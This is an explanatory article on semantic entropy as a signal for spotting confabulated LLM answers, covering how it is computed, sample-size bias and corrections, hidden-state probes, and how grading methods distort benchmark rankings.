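# Uncertainty over meaning as a sign of which open-ended answers from a language model to trust

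## What is uncertainty over meaning, and how is it computed?

Semantic entropy measures how much a language model's answers to one question differ in meaning. To compute it, a program asks the model the same question several times with randomness switched on (resampling), groups the answers that mean the same thing, and calculates how evenly the answers are spread across the groups. The score is zero when all the answers mean the same thing, even if their wording differs. It is highest when every answer means something different, which gives a user reason to doubt whichever answer they were shown. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced the measure, and *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature*, revised it.

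The measure is meant to detect only what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that another random seed would have produced a different answer. In their example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gives the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D, to the same question. Resampling does not expose a wrong answer that the model repeats in nearly every sample, for instance because its training data contained a common misconception.

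### Different words, same answer

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, often three or four characters long. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the software draws one of them at random in proportion to those probabilities, and the process repeats with the new token added to the text. Two runs on the same question can therefore part ways at the first word. The probability of a complete answer s to a question x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the ones before it:

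p(s|x) = p(s₁|x) · p(s₂|s₁, x) · p(s₃|s₁, s₂, x) · …

The usual measure of spread for such a distribution is its entropy, H = −Σ p log p, summed over all possible outcomes. Entropy is zero if one outcome has all the probability, and log k if k outcomes are equally likely. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, so a fair coin has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

Earlier researchers applied this formula directly to the answers as strings of text. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the problem with this approach using the question "What is the capital of France?". Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", with the probabilities unchanged, the entropy over strings is still 0.94, because the formula counts a paraphrase as a separate answer. To compute the semantic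 entropy, one first adds the probabilities of the two Paris answers. The probabilities become 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy drops to 0.9 × 0.1054 + 0.1 × 2.3026 = 0.33.

### Sorting the answers

The uncertainty estimate depends on which answers are grouped together, and both Oxford papers group them by bidirectional entailment. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, and two answers count as equivalent only if each entails the other. The answers have to be compared together with the question, because "Paris" on its own is not a statement and entails nothing. As a reply to the question about France, it entails "The capital of France is Paris", and the longer sentence entails the short reply.

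Because entailment must run both ways, answers that differ only in detail go into separate meaning clusters. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, the model LLaMA 2 was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the answers split into two clusters and the score came out high, though hardly anyone who asks that question cares about the day. The system can also make the opposite mistake and group answers that should be kept apart. OATML, the research group behind both papers, describes a case in its blog post *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. The question was which organ encephalitis inflames, and the system put "brain" and "central nervous system" in one cluster, even though the difference decides whether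 the answer is right.

The clustering procedure is greedy. The first answer starts a cluster. The program then compares each later answer with the first member of every existing cluster, adds it to a cluster if the two answers entail each other, and otherwise starts a new one. Ten answers need nine comparisons if they all agree and 45 if no two agree, with two entailment checks per comparison.

Comparing a new answer with only the first member of a cluster is safe if sameness of meaning is transitive, as it is in logic. Kuhn and colleagues concede that the judgments of real software are not quite transitive. The entropy can therefore depend on the order in which the answers are drawn. Suppose the software judges A equivalent to B, and B to C, but not A to C. If the answers arrive in the order A, B, C, then C gets its own cluster and the entropy is 0.64. If B arrives first, all three share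 a cluster and the entropy is zero. Kuhn and colleagues found that this caused no noticeable trouble with their short answers, where most cases were clear-cut.

Entailment can be judged with a small classifier or a general-purpose language model. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, a small model (1.5 billion parameters) trained to label pairs of sentences as entailment, neutral or contradiction. They checked it against 300 samples they had labelled by hand from each of two question sets. It was correct on 92.7% of the samples from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and about 95% of those from CoQA, where the language model answers from a supplied passage. Farquhar and colleagues, who had longer answers to sort, mostly used GPT-3.5. They gave it the question and two candidate answers and asked whether the first entailed the second. For single claims from biographies, they used DeBERTa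 with a looser rule that would have merged the two BSkyB dates. Under that rule, two answers share a meaning if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other.

The judges did less well in a later comparison with human sorting. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, wrote 131 questions with the help of a language model, collected 100 answers to each from GPT-4o-mini, and had a person sort the answers by meaning. On questions where the person saw several meanings, a small inference model and a prompted language model each agreed with the person on about 85% of answer pairs. Where the person saw only one meaning, agreement was 89% for the small model and 80% for the prompted one. Every disagreement on these single-meaning questions is a false split. If a judge wrongly puts one of ten equivalent answers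 in its own cluster, it gets 9 of the 45 pairs wrong, or 20%. That one error raises the entropy from zero to 0.33, so a score of 0.33 may reflect only a mistake in sorting.

### From clusters to a number

Let c stand for a cluster, that is, for one meaning. Its probability is the total probability of all the strings that express it, and semantic entropy is the entropy over those totals:

p(c|x) = Σ p(s|x), summed over the strings s in c

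SE(x) = −Σ p(c|x) log p(c|x), summed over all meanings c

Nobody can compute these sums exactly, because there are too many possible strings. Every practical version is an estimate from a handful of samples, which include only a few of those strings, and the ways of estimating have changed over time.

Kuhn and colleagues took the plain average of the log-probabilities of the clusters they had found, −(1/|C|) Σ log p(Cᵢ|x), where |C| is the number of clusters. As printed, this gives a rare meaning the same weight as a common one. For the Paris example, with clusters of 0.9 and 0.1, it yields 1.20 where the true value is 0.33. (An average over the sampled answers, in which a common meaning turns up often, would come out right in the long run.) The *Nature* paper weights each cluster by its probability instead:

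P(Cᵢ|x) = p(cᵢ|x) / Σ p(c|x)

SE(x) ≈ −Σ P(Cᵢ|x) log P(Cᵢ|x)

Here both sums run over the clusters in the sample. OATML says that the old and new estimators should in theory have the same expected value, but that the new one gives much better results in practice. The group also fixed tokenizer bugs that had lowered its 2023 results, which is a reason not to compare the two papers' figures too closely.

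The division in the first line is needed partly because the probabilities are adjusted for length. Without this adjustment, a long answer has a low probability merely because it is long. If every token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of five tokens has a probability of 0.59 and one of twenty tokens has a probability of 0.12. Length normalisation replaces the product of the token probabilities with their geometric mean, which is 0.9 in both cases. These values can add up to more than one, so the program has to rescale them. For example, if three samples have normalised values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and the first two mean the same thing, the cluster totals are 1.7 and 0.3. Dividing each total by their sum gives 0.85 and 0.15, and the entropy is 0.42.

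Farquhar and colleagues admit that length normalisation has little theoretical justification. It means assuming that long answers are on average no more uncertain than short ones, which is true only for some questions. In *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025) of Spotify ran the estimator with and without length normalisation and could not tell which was better.

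Discrete semantic entropy avoids the issue by ignoring token probabilities altogether. It uses only the share of samples in each cluster, so it also works with commercial models that return text and nothing else. If nᵢ of the M samples fall in cluster i, the score is −Σ (nᵢ/M) log (nᵢ/M). Suppose ten answers split into clusters of six, three and one. The score is

0.6 × 0.511 + 0.3 × 1.204 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.90 nats.

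The maximum for ten samples is ln 10 = 2.30, which occurs when no two answers agree. Although the discrete version ignores token probabilities, Farquhar and colleagues found that it performed about as well as the full version. McCabe and colleagues found that the two versions produce nearly identical cluster weights on average. The token probabilities helped mainly when the sample happened to include a very rare meaning.

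A simpler summary of the same clusters is semantic confidence, the share of samples in the largest cluster, which is 60% in the example. Entropy and semantic confidence can rank questions differently, because entropy depends on the number of clusters and how the samples are spread over them, while semantic confidence depends only on the size of the largest. A five-five split has lower entropy (0.69) than the six-three-one split, but also lower semantic confidence (50%).

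Farquhar and colleagues draw the ten samples at one setting of randomness and a separate answer at a much lower setting, as the model's best attempt. They grade the separate answer, but for ordinary questions they don't use it to compute the entropy. The score therefore describes how this model handles the question. The entropy is low if nine of the ten samples agree in meaning, even if the separate answer differs from them.

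### Judging whether the score works

An uncertainty score is useful as a warning if it is higher for wrong answers than for right ones. The standard test is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Suppose two wrong answers have scores of 0.9 and 0.3, and three right answers have scores of 0, 0.2 and 0.5. The wrong answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A score unrelated to correctness gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 in the main experiments of Farquhar and colleagues. Only the order of the scores matters, so doubling them all would not change the AUROC.

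Calibration is a stricter requirement for scores meant as probabilities. If a system gives 200 answers a confidence of 70% each, 140 of them should be right. This requirement doesn't apply to an entropy of 0.90 nats, which isn't a probability. Semantic confidence is a percentage, but one has to check against data whether 60% of the samples means a 60% chance of being right. Kuhn and colleagues say they avoided probability scores for free text because they would have to add up the probabilities of every possible way to phrase the correct answer, which is infeasible.

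The other two measures describe a system that abstains, meaning it declines to answer when the score is too high. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. If a system answers 80 of 100 questions and gets 12 of them wrong, its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 12/80, or 15%. Farquhar and colleagues instead report the share of answers that are right, 85% in this example, as "rejection accuracy" and average it over all cut-offs to get a single figure for comparing methods.

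### Temperature and the number of samples

Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly each token is drawn. Near zero, the software almost always picks the most likely token. Higher values make the probabilities more even, so less likely tokens are picked more often. A resampling method needs some randomness, because otherwise all the answers will be identical and there will be no variation to measure.

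Kuhn and colleagues got their best AUROC at a temperature of 0.5 on both question sets. At lower temperatures the samples were too alike, and at higher ones the answers got worse. At 1.5 many were nonsensical strings of words from the passage, and the accuracy of the entailment judge fell to 61%, since there is no right answer about whether two nonsensical strings mean the same thing. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, excluding the least likely tokens, and did not find the method particularly sensitive to such sampling details. The two studies used different models (untuned OPT in 2023, models tuned for chat or instructions in 2024), which may be enough to explain the difference.

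Kuhn and colleagues tried drawing up to twenty answers and saw no significant gain after ten, which became the customary number. OATML considers about five plenty. It estimates that the whole method, including the entailment checks, takes roughly ten times as much computation as generating a single answer.

### Why a few samples give too low a score

Those recommendations concern how well the score ranks questions. Five or ten samples give poor estimates of the entropy itself, and these estimates tend to be too low. For example, if a model has two equally likely answers, the true entropy is 0.69. With two samples, the discrete score is 0 when they agree and 0.69 when they differ. Each happens half the time, so the average score is 0.35, half the true value. Larger samples shrink the gap but do not close it, because meanings that were never sampled add nothing to the sum.

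Ten samples can easily miss a meaning even when there are only a few. McCabe and colleagues work through a model in which the second most common meaning is half as likely as the first, the third is a third as likely as the first, and so on. With five meanings, the rarest has a probability of about 0.088, so it appears less than once in ten samples on average, and about 40% of sets of ten will miss it.

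To measure the shortfall, they drew 100 answers per question from each of five open models of 3.8 to 12 billion parameters and treated the entropy of all 100 as the true value. This is an assumption, since the real distribution is unknown, but they show that the later samples add little new information. Against this reference, the ten-sample discrete score did worst on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with up to 15 reference answers each. Its mean squared error was between 1.64 and 2.04 depending on the model, or a typical error of 1.3 to 1.4 nats. Part of this error is unavoidable because the score cannot exceed 2.30 with ten samples but can reach 4.61 with a hundred. On HotpotQA, where each question has one correct answer, the mean squared error ranged from 0.09 to 0.68. The version with token probabilities fell short in the same way.

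Ecologists have long faced the same problem when estimating how many species live in a forest, because a limited catch will miss some of them. McCabe and colleagues borrow the ecologists' method, which goes back to I. J. Good and Alan Turing and uses the number of species seen exactly once. If many meanings appear only once among the samples, there are probably more that have not appeared at all. With f₁ such singletons in n samples, the estimated share already seen is Ĉ = 1 − f₁/n. (Statisticians call this sample coverage, which is different from the share of questions answered.) The six-three-one example has one singleton in ten samples, so Ĉ = 0.9, and dividing the three observed meanings by 0.9 gives an estimated total of about 3.3.

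The corrected entropy first shrinks each observed share p̂ᵢ to make room for the unseen, and then divides each term by the chance that a meaning that common would have shown up at all:

H = −Σ Ĉp̂ᵢ log(Ĉp̂ᵢ) / (1 − (1 − Ĉp̂ᵢ)ⁿ)

For ten answers in groups of six, three and one, this gives 1.06, up from 0.90. Most of the increase comes from the single answer in the last group, which now gets extra weight to account for other rare meanings that the sample missed.

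The formula fails when all ten answers differ in meaning, which is when uncertainty is greatest. Every meaning is then a singleton, so Ĉ is zero and the estimated number of meanings is undefined. In that case, McCabe and colleagues use a second way of counting meanings, based on the graph methods described below. Otherwise, they take the larger of the two counts. Their hybrid had the lowest error of the three discrete estimators on every model and dataset they tried. On BioASQ, the mean squared error fell to between 0.69 and 0.83. The hybrid can also estimate too high. For three questions to one model, a very rare meaning appeared within the first ten samples, and the correction inflated the estimate.

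Ciosek and colleagues approach the problem as Bayesians. Before seeing any samples, their program holds a belief about how probability might be divided among the meanings (a Dirichlet distribution, the standard choice for unknown shares). Each sample updates the belief, and the score is the average entropy under it. The practical effect is that agreement between very few samples no longer counts as certainty. Take the simplest case, with two possible meanings and a flat prior. If two samples agree, the discrete score is zero, but the Bayesian estimate is

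(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) − ¾ × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) − ¼ × 1 = 0.46.

After ten samples that all agree, it is down to 0.25.

The full method also uses the token probabilities of the sampled strings to set a minimum probability for each meaning, because a meaning must be at least as probable as the phrasings of it that have already appeared. The number of possible meanings is unknown, so the program averages over a range of numbers, weighting each by how often it occurred in 200 practice questions from the same dataset. This makes the score useful even with a single sample, because a string with a probability close to 1 leaves little probability for other meanings. The program can also keep sampling until its entropy estimate is precise enough, so that hard questions get more samples than easy ones.

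Across three models and four datasets, Ciosek and colleagues' estimator needed on average 59% of the samples to match the AUROC of the earlier estimators. The benefit is largest with few samples. For Llama 2 on TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.74 with two samples, compared with 0.67 for the discrete version, and 0.76 with five samples, compared with 0.73. For a larger Mistral model on the same questions, the two methods had the same AUROC by five samples. In *Mind the Unseen Mass*, Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026) present a newer estimator that combines two signals differently depending on how much of the distribution the samples seem to have covered. They also report the largest gains with the fewest samples.

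These errors matter even to a user who only wants a warning. If estimated entropy fell short by the same amount for every question, the ranking and the AUROC would not change. But the shortfall is zero for a question with one possible answer and large for one with twenty, so it squeezes the scores together. Small samples also make the scores coarse. The discrete score can take only two values with two samples and seven with five, which leaves many questions tied. As McCabe and colleagues note, a judge that splits equivalent answers too readily raises the score instead of lowering it, and there is no reason why the two errors should cancel on any given question.

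### Degrees of similarity instead of clusters

Other methods score how similar each pair of answers is, rather than deciding whether they mean the same thing, and compute the spread from those scores. Hard clusters give the same entropy to a model that alternates between "1998" and "1 October 1998" as to one that alternates between "1998" and "2003", which seems wrong. One can picture the answers as points in a network, with thicker lines between answers that are closer in meaning.

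Kernel language entropy is a prominent example. In the version that McCabe and colleagues describe and test, each direction of entailment between two answers adds 1 to the weight of the line connecting them, a neutral verdict adds 0.5, and a contradiction adds nothing. Two paraphrases therefore get a weight of 2, a date and its year get 1.5, and two different years get 0. The weights go into a matrix called the graph Laplacian, L, which encodes how well connected the network is. The method then takes the matrix exponential e^(−tL), which spreads similarity along the lines to a degree set by t. It scales the resulting matrix so that its eigenvalues λ sum to one, and computes the entropy −Σ λ log λ, with eigenvalues in place of cluster shares.

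With only two answers, one can calculate the score by hand. At the default t = 0.3, two contradictory answers score 0.69, the date and the year score 0.60, and two paraphrases score 0.54. This order is sensible, and the partial agreement falls between the extremes, whereas hard clustering would have treated it as full disagreement. But two answers with the same meaning no longer score zero, so the score is harder to interpret than semantic entropy, where zero meant that all the answers agreed.

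A related technique counts meanings in the same kind of network without sorting the answers into separate groups. If the answers fell into perfectly separate groups, the normalised Laplacian would have one eigenvalue of zero for each group. Real answers give eigenvalues near zero instead, and the sum of max(0, 1 − λ) over the eigenvalues λ serves as a fractional count. This is the second count in the hybrid of McCabe and colleagues. In their ranking of methods for spotting wrong answers, it shared the top places with kernel language entropy and the hybrid count. A third variant, semantic nearest neighbour entropy, scores each answer by its summed similarity to all the others. The version they tested measures similarity by shared word sequences, so the score still partly depends on wording.

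Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, address the order problem in greedy clustering. They first compute all the pairwise similarities from a mixture of entailment scores and sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that place a sentence near others on the same topic). They include entailment because two sentences can be close in topic and still contradict each other. Each answer then belongs to several groups at once, in proportions that sum to one, so no answer starts a cluster just because it was processed first. For the final score they use Rényi entropy, a generalisation of Shannon entropy with a parameter that sets how much rare meanings count relative to common ones. They report steadier estimates when samples are few and the entailment judgments are noisy. Like the other variants, this one requires choices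 that plain clustering does not: a similarity function, a kernel or a number of groups, and a value for each parameter.

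## How well does it pick out wrong short answers, compared with cheaper signals?

The main evidence for semantic entropy comes from Farquhar and colleagues, who put questions from five datasets to six open models. Semantic entropy separated wrong answers from right ones with a mean AUROC of 0.79, while three alternative signals scored about 0.69. Later comparisons on newer models are less favourable, but some of them grade answers by methods that distort the ranking, which explains part of the disagreement.

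### The 2024 experiments

The five datasets cover trivia (TriviaQA), Wikipedia articles (SQuAD), biomedicine (BioASQ), real Google searches (NQ-Open) and school arithmetic (SVAMP). Farquhar and colleagues drew 400 test questions from each. They withheld the source passages that some datasets supply, because the models made too few mistakes with them. They tested three sizes of LLaMA 2 Chat, two of Falcon Instruct, and Mistral Instruct, ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters. The models answered in single sentences averaging about 96 characters, and GPT-4 judged whether each answer meant the same as the reference answer.

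Across the 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy with ten samples had a mean AUROC of 0.790. The means for the other methods were 0.698 for P(True) (in which the model rates its own answer), 0.691 for plain entropy over strings, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal states. Semantic entropy therefore puts about 21 in 100 pairs of a right and a wrong answer in the wrong order, compared with 30 or 31 for the other methods. Its averages stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. The paper gives no standard errors for the overall figures, on the grounds that consistency across datasets better shows how much the results vary.

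The comparison with plain entropy best shows how much meaning clusters help, because both measures use the same ten samples. The difference of 0.10 therefore comes from the grouping.

These figures understate how well semantic entropy detects confabulations, because some of the wrong answers in the test are ones that a model repeats every time. But all six models date from 2023, several generations ago. Farquhar and colleagues found that P(True) improved with model size and suggested that it might become more competitive for very capable models.

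### What each signal needs

Two of the three signals compared with semantic entropy in that experiment took almost as much computation, because they also needed ten samples. The signals differ in how much computation they add to producing an ordinary answer, how much access to the model they need, and whether someone has to supply questions with known answers.

| Signal | Extra work per question | Access to the model | Labelled examples |
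|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | none | token probabilities | none |
| Stated confidence | a few more tokens | text only | none |
| Accuracy probe | almost none | hidden states | hundreds or thousands |
| Semantic entropy probe | almost none | hidden states | none |
| P(True), 2024 version | ten samples and one more query | token probabilities | up to 20 |
| Plain entropy | ten samples | token probabilities | none |
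| Discrete semantic entropy | ten samples and 18 to 90 entailment checks | text only | none |

The last row follows from the clustering procedure. Ten answers need between 9 and 45 comparisons, with two checks each. A small entailment classifier can make these checks with little compute, but a general-purpose language model needs a separate query for each one. For short answers, the checks can involve more text than the samples, since even the minimum of 18 prompts contains 36 copies of answers and repeats the question and instructions each time. Drawing the samples in parallel reduces the delay but not the total compute. More efficient estimators, like those Ciosek and colleagues propose, need fewer samples, though still several on hard questions.

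Token probability takes the least extra computation of these signals, because the software already calculates it while generating the answer. But it depends on the answer's wording and length as well as its meaning.

The 2024 version of P(True) gives the model a list of its own sampled answers, followed by its most likely answer, and asks whether that answer is (a) true or (b) false. The score is the probability of the token "a". The prompt starts with up to 20 examples from the same dataset, each with the correct verdict. A model can learn from these examples that an answer is probably wrong when the samples disagree, so P(True) is partly another way of using resampling. A simpler version leaves out the samples and asks only whether the answer is true, which takes a single short query.

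Any chat model can be asked to state its confidence in words or as a percentage, including commercial models that return only text. But the stated confidence is also generated text, and "90% sure" may not match how often the model would give the same answer again.

### When resampling adds information

Repeated sampling is wasteful if the answer is a single token and the token probabilities are available. In a multiple-choice test, for example, one pass gives the model's exact probabilities for A, B, C and D, which repeated sampling would only estimate.

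Token probabilities can hide uncertainty when the answer takes several tokens. Suppose an answer of 20 tokens contains one even choice between two names, and every other token is certain. The entropy at the choice is 0.69 nats, but the average over all the tokens is only 0.035, which looks like near-certainty even though half the samples will name a different person. The same happens if a model reasons before it answers a multiple-choice question. The reasoning settles the answer before the model writes the final letter, so that letter has a probability near 1, even though another run might have reached a different letter.

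*Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Mudgal, 2026) reports an extreme version of this contrast in models of about one billion parameters or fewer. In 32 of 35 combinations of model pair and dataset, the mean token entropy was below 0.01 bits for both right and wrong answers. In one example, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters answered "D" to a four-option question whose correct answer was B, with a token entropy of 0.000. Five sampled answers were D, A, B, D and C, which gives a semantic entropy of 1.92 bits (1.33 nats) out of a possible 2.32 bits. Because the semantic entropy was high, the system passed the question to a larger model, which answered B.

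These numbers are inconsistent. According to the paper, the tokens in such answers have probabilities above 0.999. The sampling settings kept only the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability, so a letter with a probability of 0.999 would have come up every time. The five samples must have come from a different distribution than the one used to calculate the entropy. Perhaps some of them contained other text before the letter, but Mudgal does not explain the discrepancy. The example still shows that a system can report near-zero token entropy for an answer that changes from run to run, but it is only weak evidence that the probabilities of small models contain no useful information.

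The benefit was also uneven. Of the seven approaches Mudgal compared, sending questions with high semantic entropy to a larger model was the most accurate in 13 of the 35 combinations, and using the small model alone was the most accurate in 11. With only 20 to 50 questions per combination, chance could account for many of these differences. Routing typically used about 640 tokens per question, compared with 2 to 120 for the small model alone. It brought no gain with Gemma3-1B, one of the small models, because that model kept repeating the same wrong answers.

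### Reading the uncertainty from hidden states

Before a language model produces a token, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, that encodes the text so far. A probe is a small classifier that takes one of these lists as input. It adds almost no computation because the model computes its hidden states anyway. Probes require access to the model's internals, so for most commercial models only the developer can use them.

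The obvious design is an accuracy probe, a classifier trained on questions with known answers to predict from the model's hidden state whether the model's answer was right. The trained classifier in the 2024 experiments was of this kind, and it lost accuracy when its training questions came from a different dataset than the test questions. This is a serious problem for a warning signal, since users ask about things that aren't in the training set.

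In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained the classifier to predict semantic entropy instead. For each training question, the model gives one answer by always choosing the most likely token, and the program stores the hidden state at a chosen layer and position. The model then gives ten more answers at temperature 1, from which the program computes the discrete semantic entropy. The program divides the scores into "high" and "low" at the cut-off that minimizes the total squared distance between each score and its group's mean. Scores of 0, 0.3, 1.5 and 1.9, for example, would be split between 0.3 and 1.5. It then trains a logistic regression to predict the group from the hidden state. The ten extra answers are needed only for training, which doesn't require the right answers to the questions.

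The probes predicted whether semantic entropy was high or low with an AUROC of roughly 0.7 to 0.95 in the better layers. Some of the highest values are misleading because BioASQ contains many yes-no questions. These tend to have low entropy because there are few possible answers, so a probe can do well just by recognising the type of question. A test with added context is more convincing. When Kossen and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B a passage containing the answer, its accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 26% to 78% and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates fell too, although its training data had no such passages. A probe on the last token of the question did only slightly worse than one on the end of the answer, so a system could decide not to answer before generating any text.

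The two kinds of probe detected wrong answers about equally well on the datasets they had trained on. Depending on the model, the average AUROC of the semantic entropy probes was between 0.02 lower and 0.03 higher than that of the accuracy probes. On datasets they had not seen, it was 0.02 to 0.11 higher. Kossen and colleagues suggest that semantic entropy is easier to find in the model's hidden states because it is a property of the model, while correctness also depends on the world. But in their tests with short answers, the probes did worse than the methods that draw ten samples, including plain entropy and P(True). A probe trained to predict semantic entropy should also miss the errors that semantic entropy misses, such as those the model repeats consistently, which an accuracy probe could in principle learn to detect.

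Accuracy probes look better in a multilingual comparison, *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* by Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026). With four models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and questions in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, classifiers on internal states outperformed both semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT, another resampling method. But the setup favoured the classifiers. Many of the questions followed one template, such as "What is the capital of X?", and each classifier trained on about 2,000 labelled examples of the same type as the test questions. The comparison also used an unusual version of semantic entropy, which put answers in the same cluster if their sentence embeddings were similar enough. That test is looser than bidirectional entailment and may merge the names of two different towns. The classifiers performed poorly when they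 were trained on English and tested on another language, which fits earlier findings that accuracy probes work well on familiar questions and much less well elsewhere.

### Results on newer models

*Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models*, a systematic review by Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues (2025), includes its own benchmark, and its July 2026 revision covers models up to GPT-5.2. On TriviaQA, the answer's probability had an AUROC of 0.79 for GPT-4 and 0.77 for GPT-4o, but only 0.53 to 0.62 for three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The confidence that models stated in words, on a scale from "very high" to "very low", had an AUROC of about 0.60 for GPT-5.2 and 0.59 for DeepSeek-R1. A scale with so few steps leaves many answers tied, and each tie counts as half a success, which pulls the AUROC towards 0.5.

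The review tested semantic entropy on two of the small open models. On TriviaQA, it did not consistently beat signals that need only one answer. On Natural Questions, a harder set, semantic entropy had the best calibration after its scores were converted into probabilities, with an average gap of two to three percentage points between confidence and accuracy. Good calibration is not much of an advantage by itself, because one can often fix poor calibration afterwards. For Qwen2.5 7B on Natural Questions, rescaling the answer probabilities with a single fitted parameter reduced the average gap from 54 percentage points to under 2, while the AUROC stayed at 0.617.

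The most careful recent comparison is *A Tale of Two Error Categories* by Ilia and Aziz (2026), in which people graded the answers. It covers four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with half a billion to 8 billion parameters, and three question sets: TriviaQA, the ambiguous questions in AmbigQA, and the unambiguous ones. Each of the 12 combinations of model and question set has 100 answers. Ilia and Aziz computed seven uncertainty measures for each combination, drawing ten samples per question for the measures that needed them.

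Semantic entropy did not come first in any of the 12 comparisons. P(True) and stated confidence each came first in three, as did a measure related to semantic confidence, the share of samples that do not contradict the graded answer. The probability of the answer came first in the other three, twice with a correction for length and once without. Semantic entropy never came last, and it beat plain entropy in at least the nine comparisons where plain entropy did. This supports the 2024 finding that grouping by meaning improves on counting strings, but semantic entropy's earlier lead over the other signals did not carry over to these models.

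No other measure was reliable either. The share of non-contradicting samples ranked first for both Qwen models on TriviaQA, with AUROCs of 0.82 and 0.73, but last for both Llama models on the same questions. P(True) was the best measure for Qwen2.5 7B on AmbigQA, with an AUROC of 0.84 on the unambiguous questions, but it was no better than chance (0.49) for the smallest Qwen model on TriviaQA. Some of this variation must be noise. If half of 100 answers are wrong, an AUROC of 0.76 has a standard error of about 0.05, so differences of less than 0.1 between two measures mean little. Picking the best of seven measures also favours whichever did well by chance on those 100 answers.

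None of these three studies from 2025 and 2026 ran semantic entropy on a model larger than 70 billion parameters, so they don't show whether it would still do better than P(True) or stated confidence on the largest current models. The trend in P(True) suggests that outperforming it would be harder on those models.

### How grading changes the ranking

Ilia and Aziz tested stated confidence with Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA and reported an AUROC of 0.92. Abbasli and colleagues tested it with the same model and dataset and reported 0.56. The two studies used different prompts and graded answers differently. Abbasli and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its BLEU score, which measures overlap in word sequences with the reference answer, exceeded 0.3. The average BLEU score for this model and method was 0.033. Since BLEU cannot be negative, at most 11% of the answers can have passed. GPT-4's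 average score fell from 0.72 to 0.05 when the prompt asked it to reason first, mainly because a chain of reasoning shares few word sequences with a one-line reference. Under this grading, the AUROC measures how well confidence predicts a brief answer in the expected words at least as much as how well it predicts a correct one.

A single grading mistake can raise or lower the AUROC. In the earlier example, two wrong answers had uncertainty scores of 0.9 and 0.3, three right answers had scores of 0, 0.2 and 0.5, and the AUROC was 0.83. If the grader wrongly rejects the right answer that scored 0, the AUROC drops to 0.50. If it wrongly rejects the one that scored 0.5, the AUROC rises to 1. The grader is right about four of the five answers in both cases, so we can't tell from its accuracy whether the AUROC is too high or too low.

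Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) prove in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that if a grader's mistakes are unrelated to the uncertainty score, they add noise and may pull the AUROC towards 0.5, but don't favour any particular method. They also prove that the AUROC is biased when the mistakes and the score both depend on a third factor, and that collecting more data does not remove this bias.

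Answer length can affect both the grade and the uncertainty score. A common grader, ROUGE-L F1, combines the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer, in order, with the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference. For the reference "Paris", the answer "Paris" gets 1. The answer "The capital of France is Paris" contains the whole reference, but only one of its six words matches, so it gets 2 × 1 × (1/6) / (1 + 1/6) = 0.29. At the usual cut-off of 0.5, the grader marks it wrong. An answer's probability also falls as it gets longer, so using low probability as a sign of uncertainty will appear to detect an error here, when both numbers just reflect the answer's length.

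Santilli and colleagues compared eight uncertainty methods under seven graders, on four datasets and four models. They included answer length as if it were an uncertainty score. Length was competitive with real methods under graders based on word overlap or embeddings, but it came last when language models did the grading. Four people each labelled the same 450 answers, and the language models agreed with them better than the other graders did. The paper suggests that length bias may have inflated the ranking of sequence probability in LM-Polygraph, a 2023 benchmark by Fadeeva and colleagues.

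Ilia and Aziz found that poor graders lower the scores of the best uncertainty measures most. They sorted graders by F1 score, which rates agreement with people from 0 to 1, and called those below 0.3 bad. For Qwen2.5 7B on TriviaQA, plain entropy was the worst of the seven measures under human grading, with an AUROC of 0.67, but under the bad graders it averaged 0.96 and usually came first. The best measure under human grading fell from 0.82 to 0.71 and usually ranked near the bottom. Wrongly rejecting right answers lowers the score of a good measure but not of one unrelated to correctness, because the good measure gives those answers high confidence and so appears to have been confident about errors.

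Good graders cause smaller errors, but even those with an F1 above 0.7 lowered the AUROC of the best measure by as much as 0.11. Among graders with similar F1 scores, some reproduced the human ranking of the measures much better than others. An F1 score does not show whether a grader's mistakes are on answers that a given measure was confident about.

Researchers seldom check whether automated graders mark answers correctly. Ilia and Aziz surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation from the main computational linguistics venues between 2020 and March 2026. Of these, 61 used an automated grader, and only 14 of those 61 compared its marks with human judgment.

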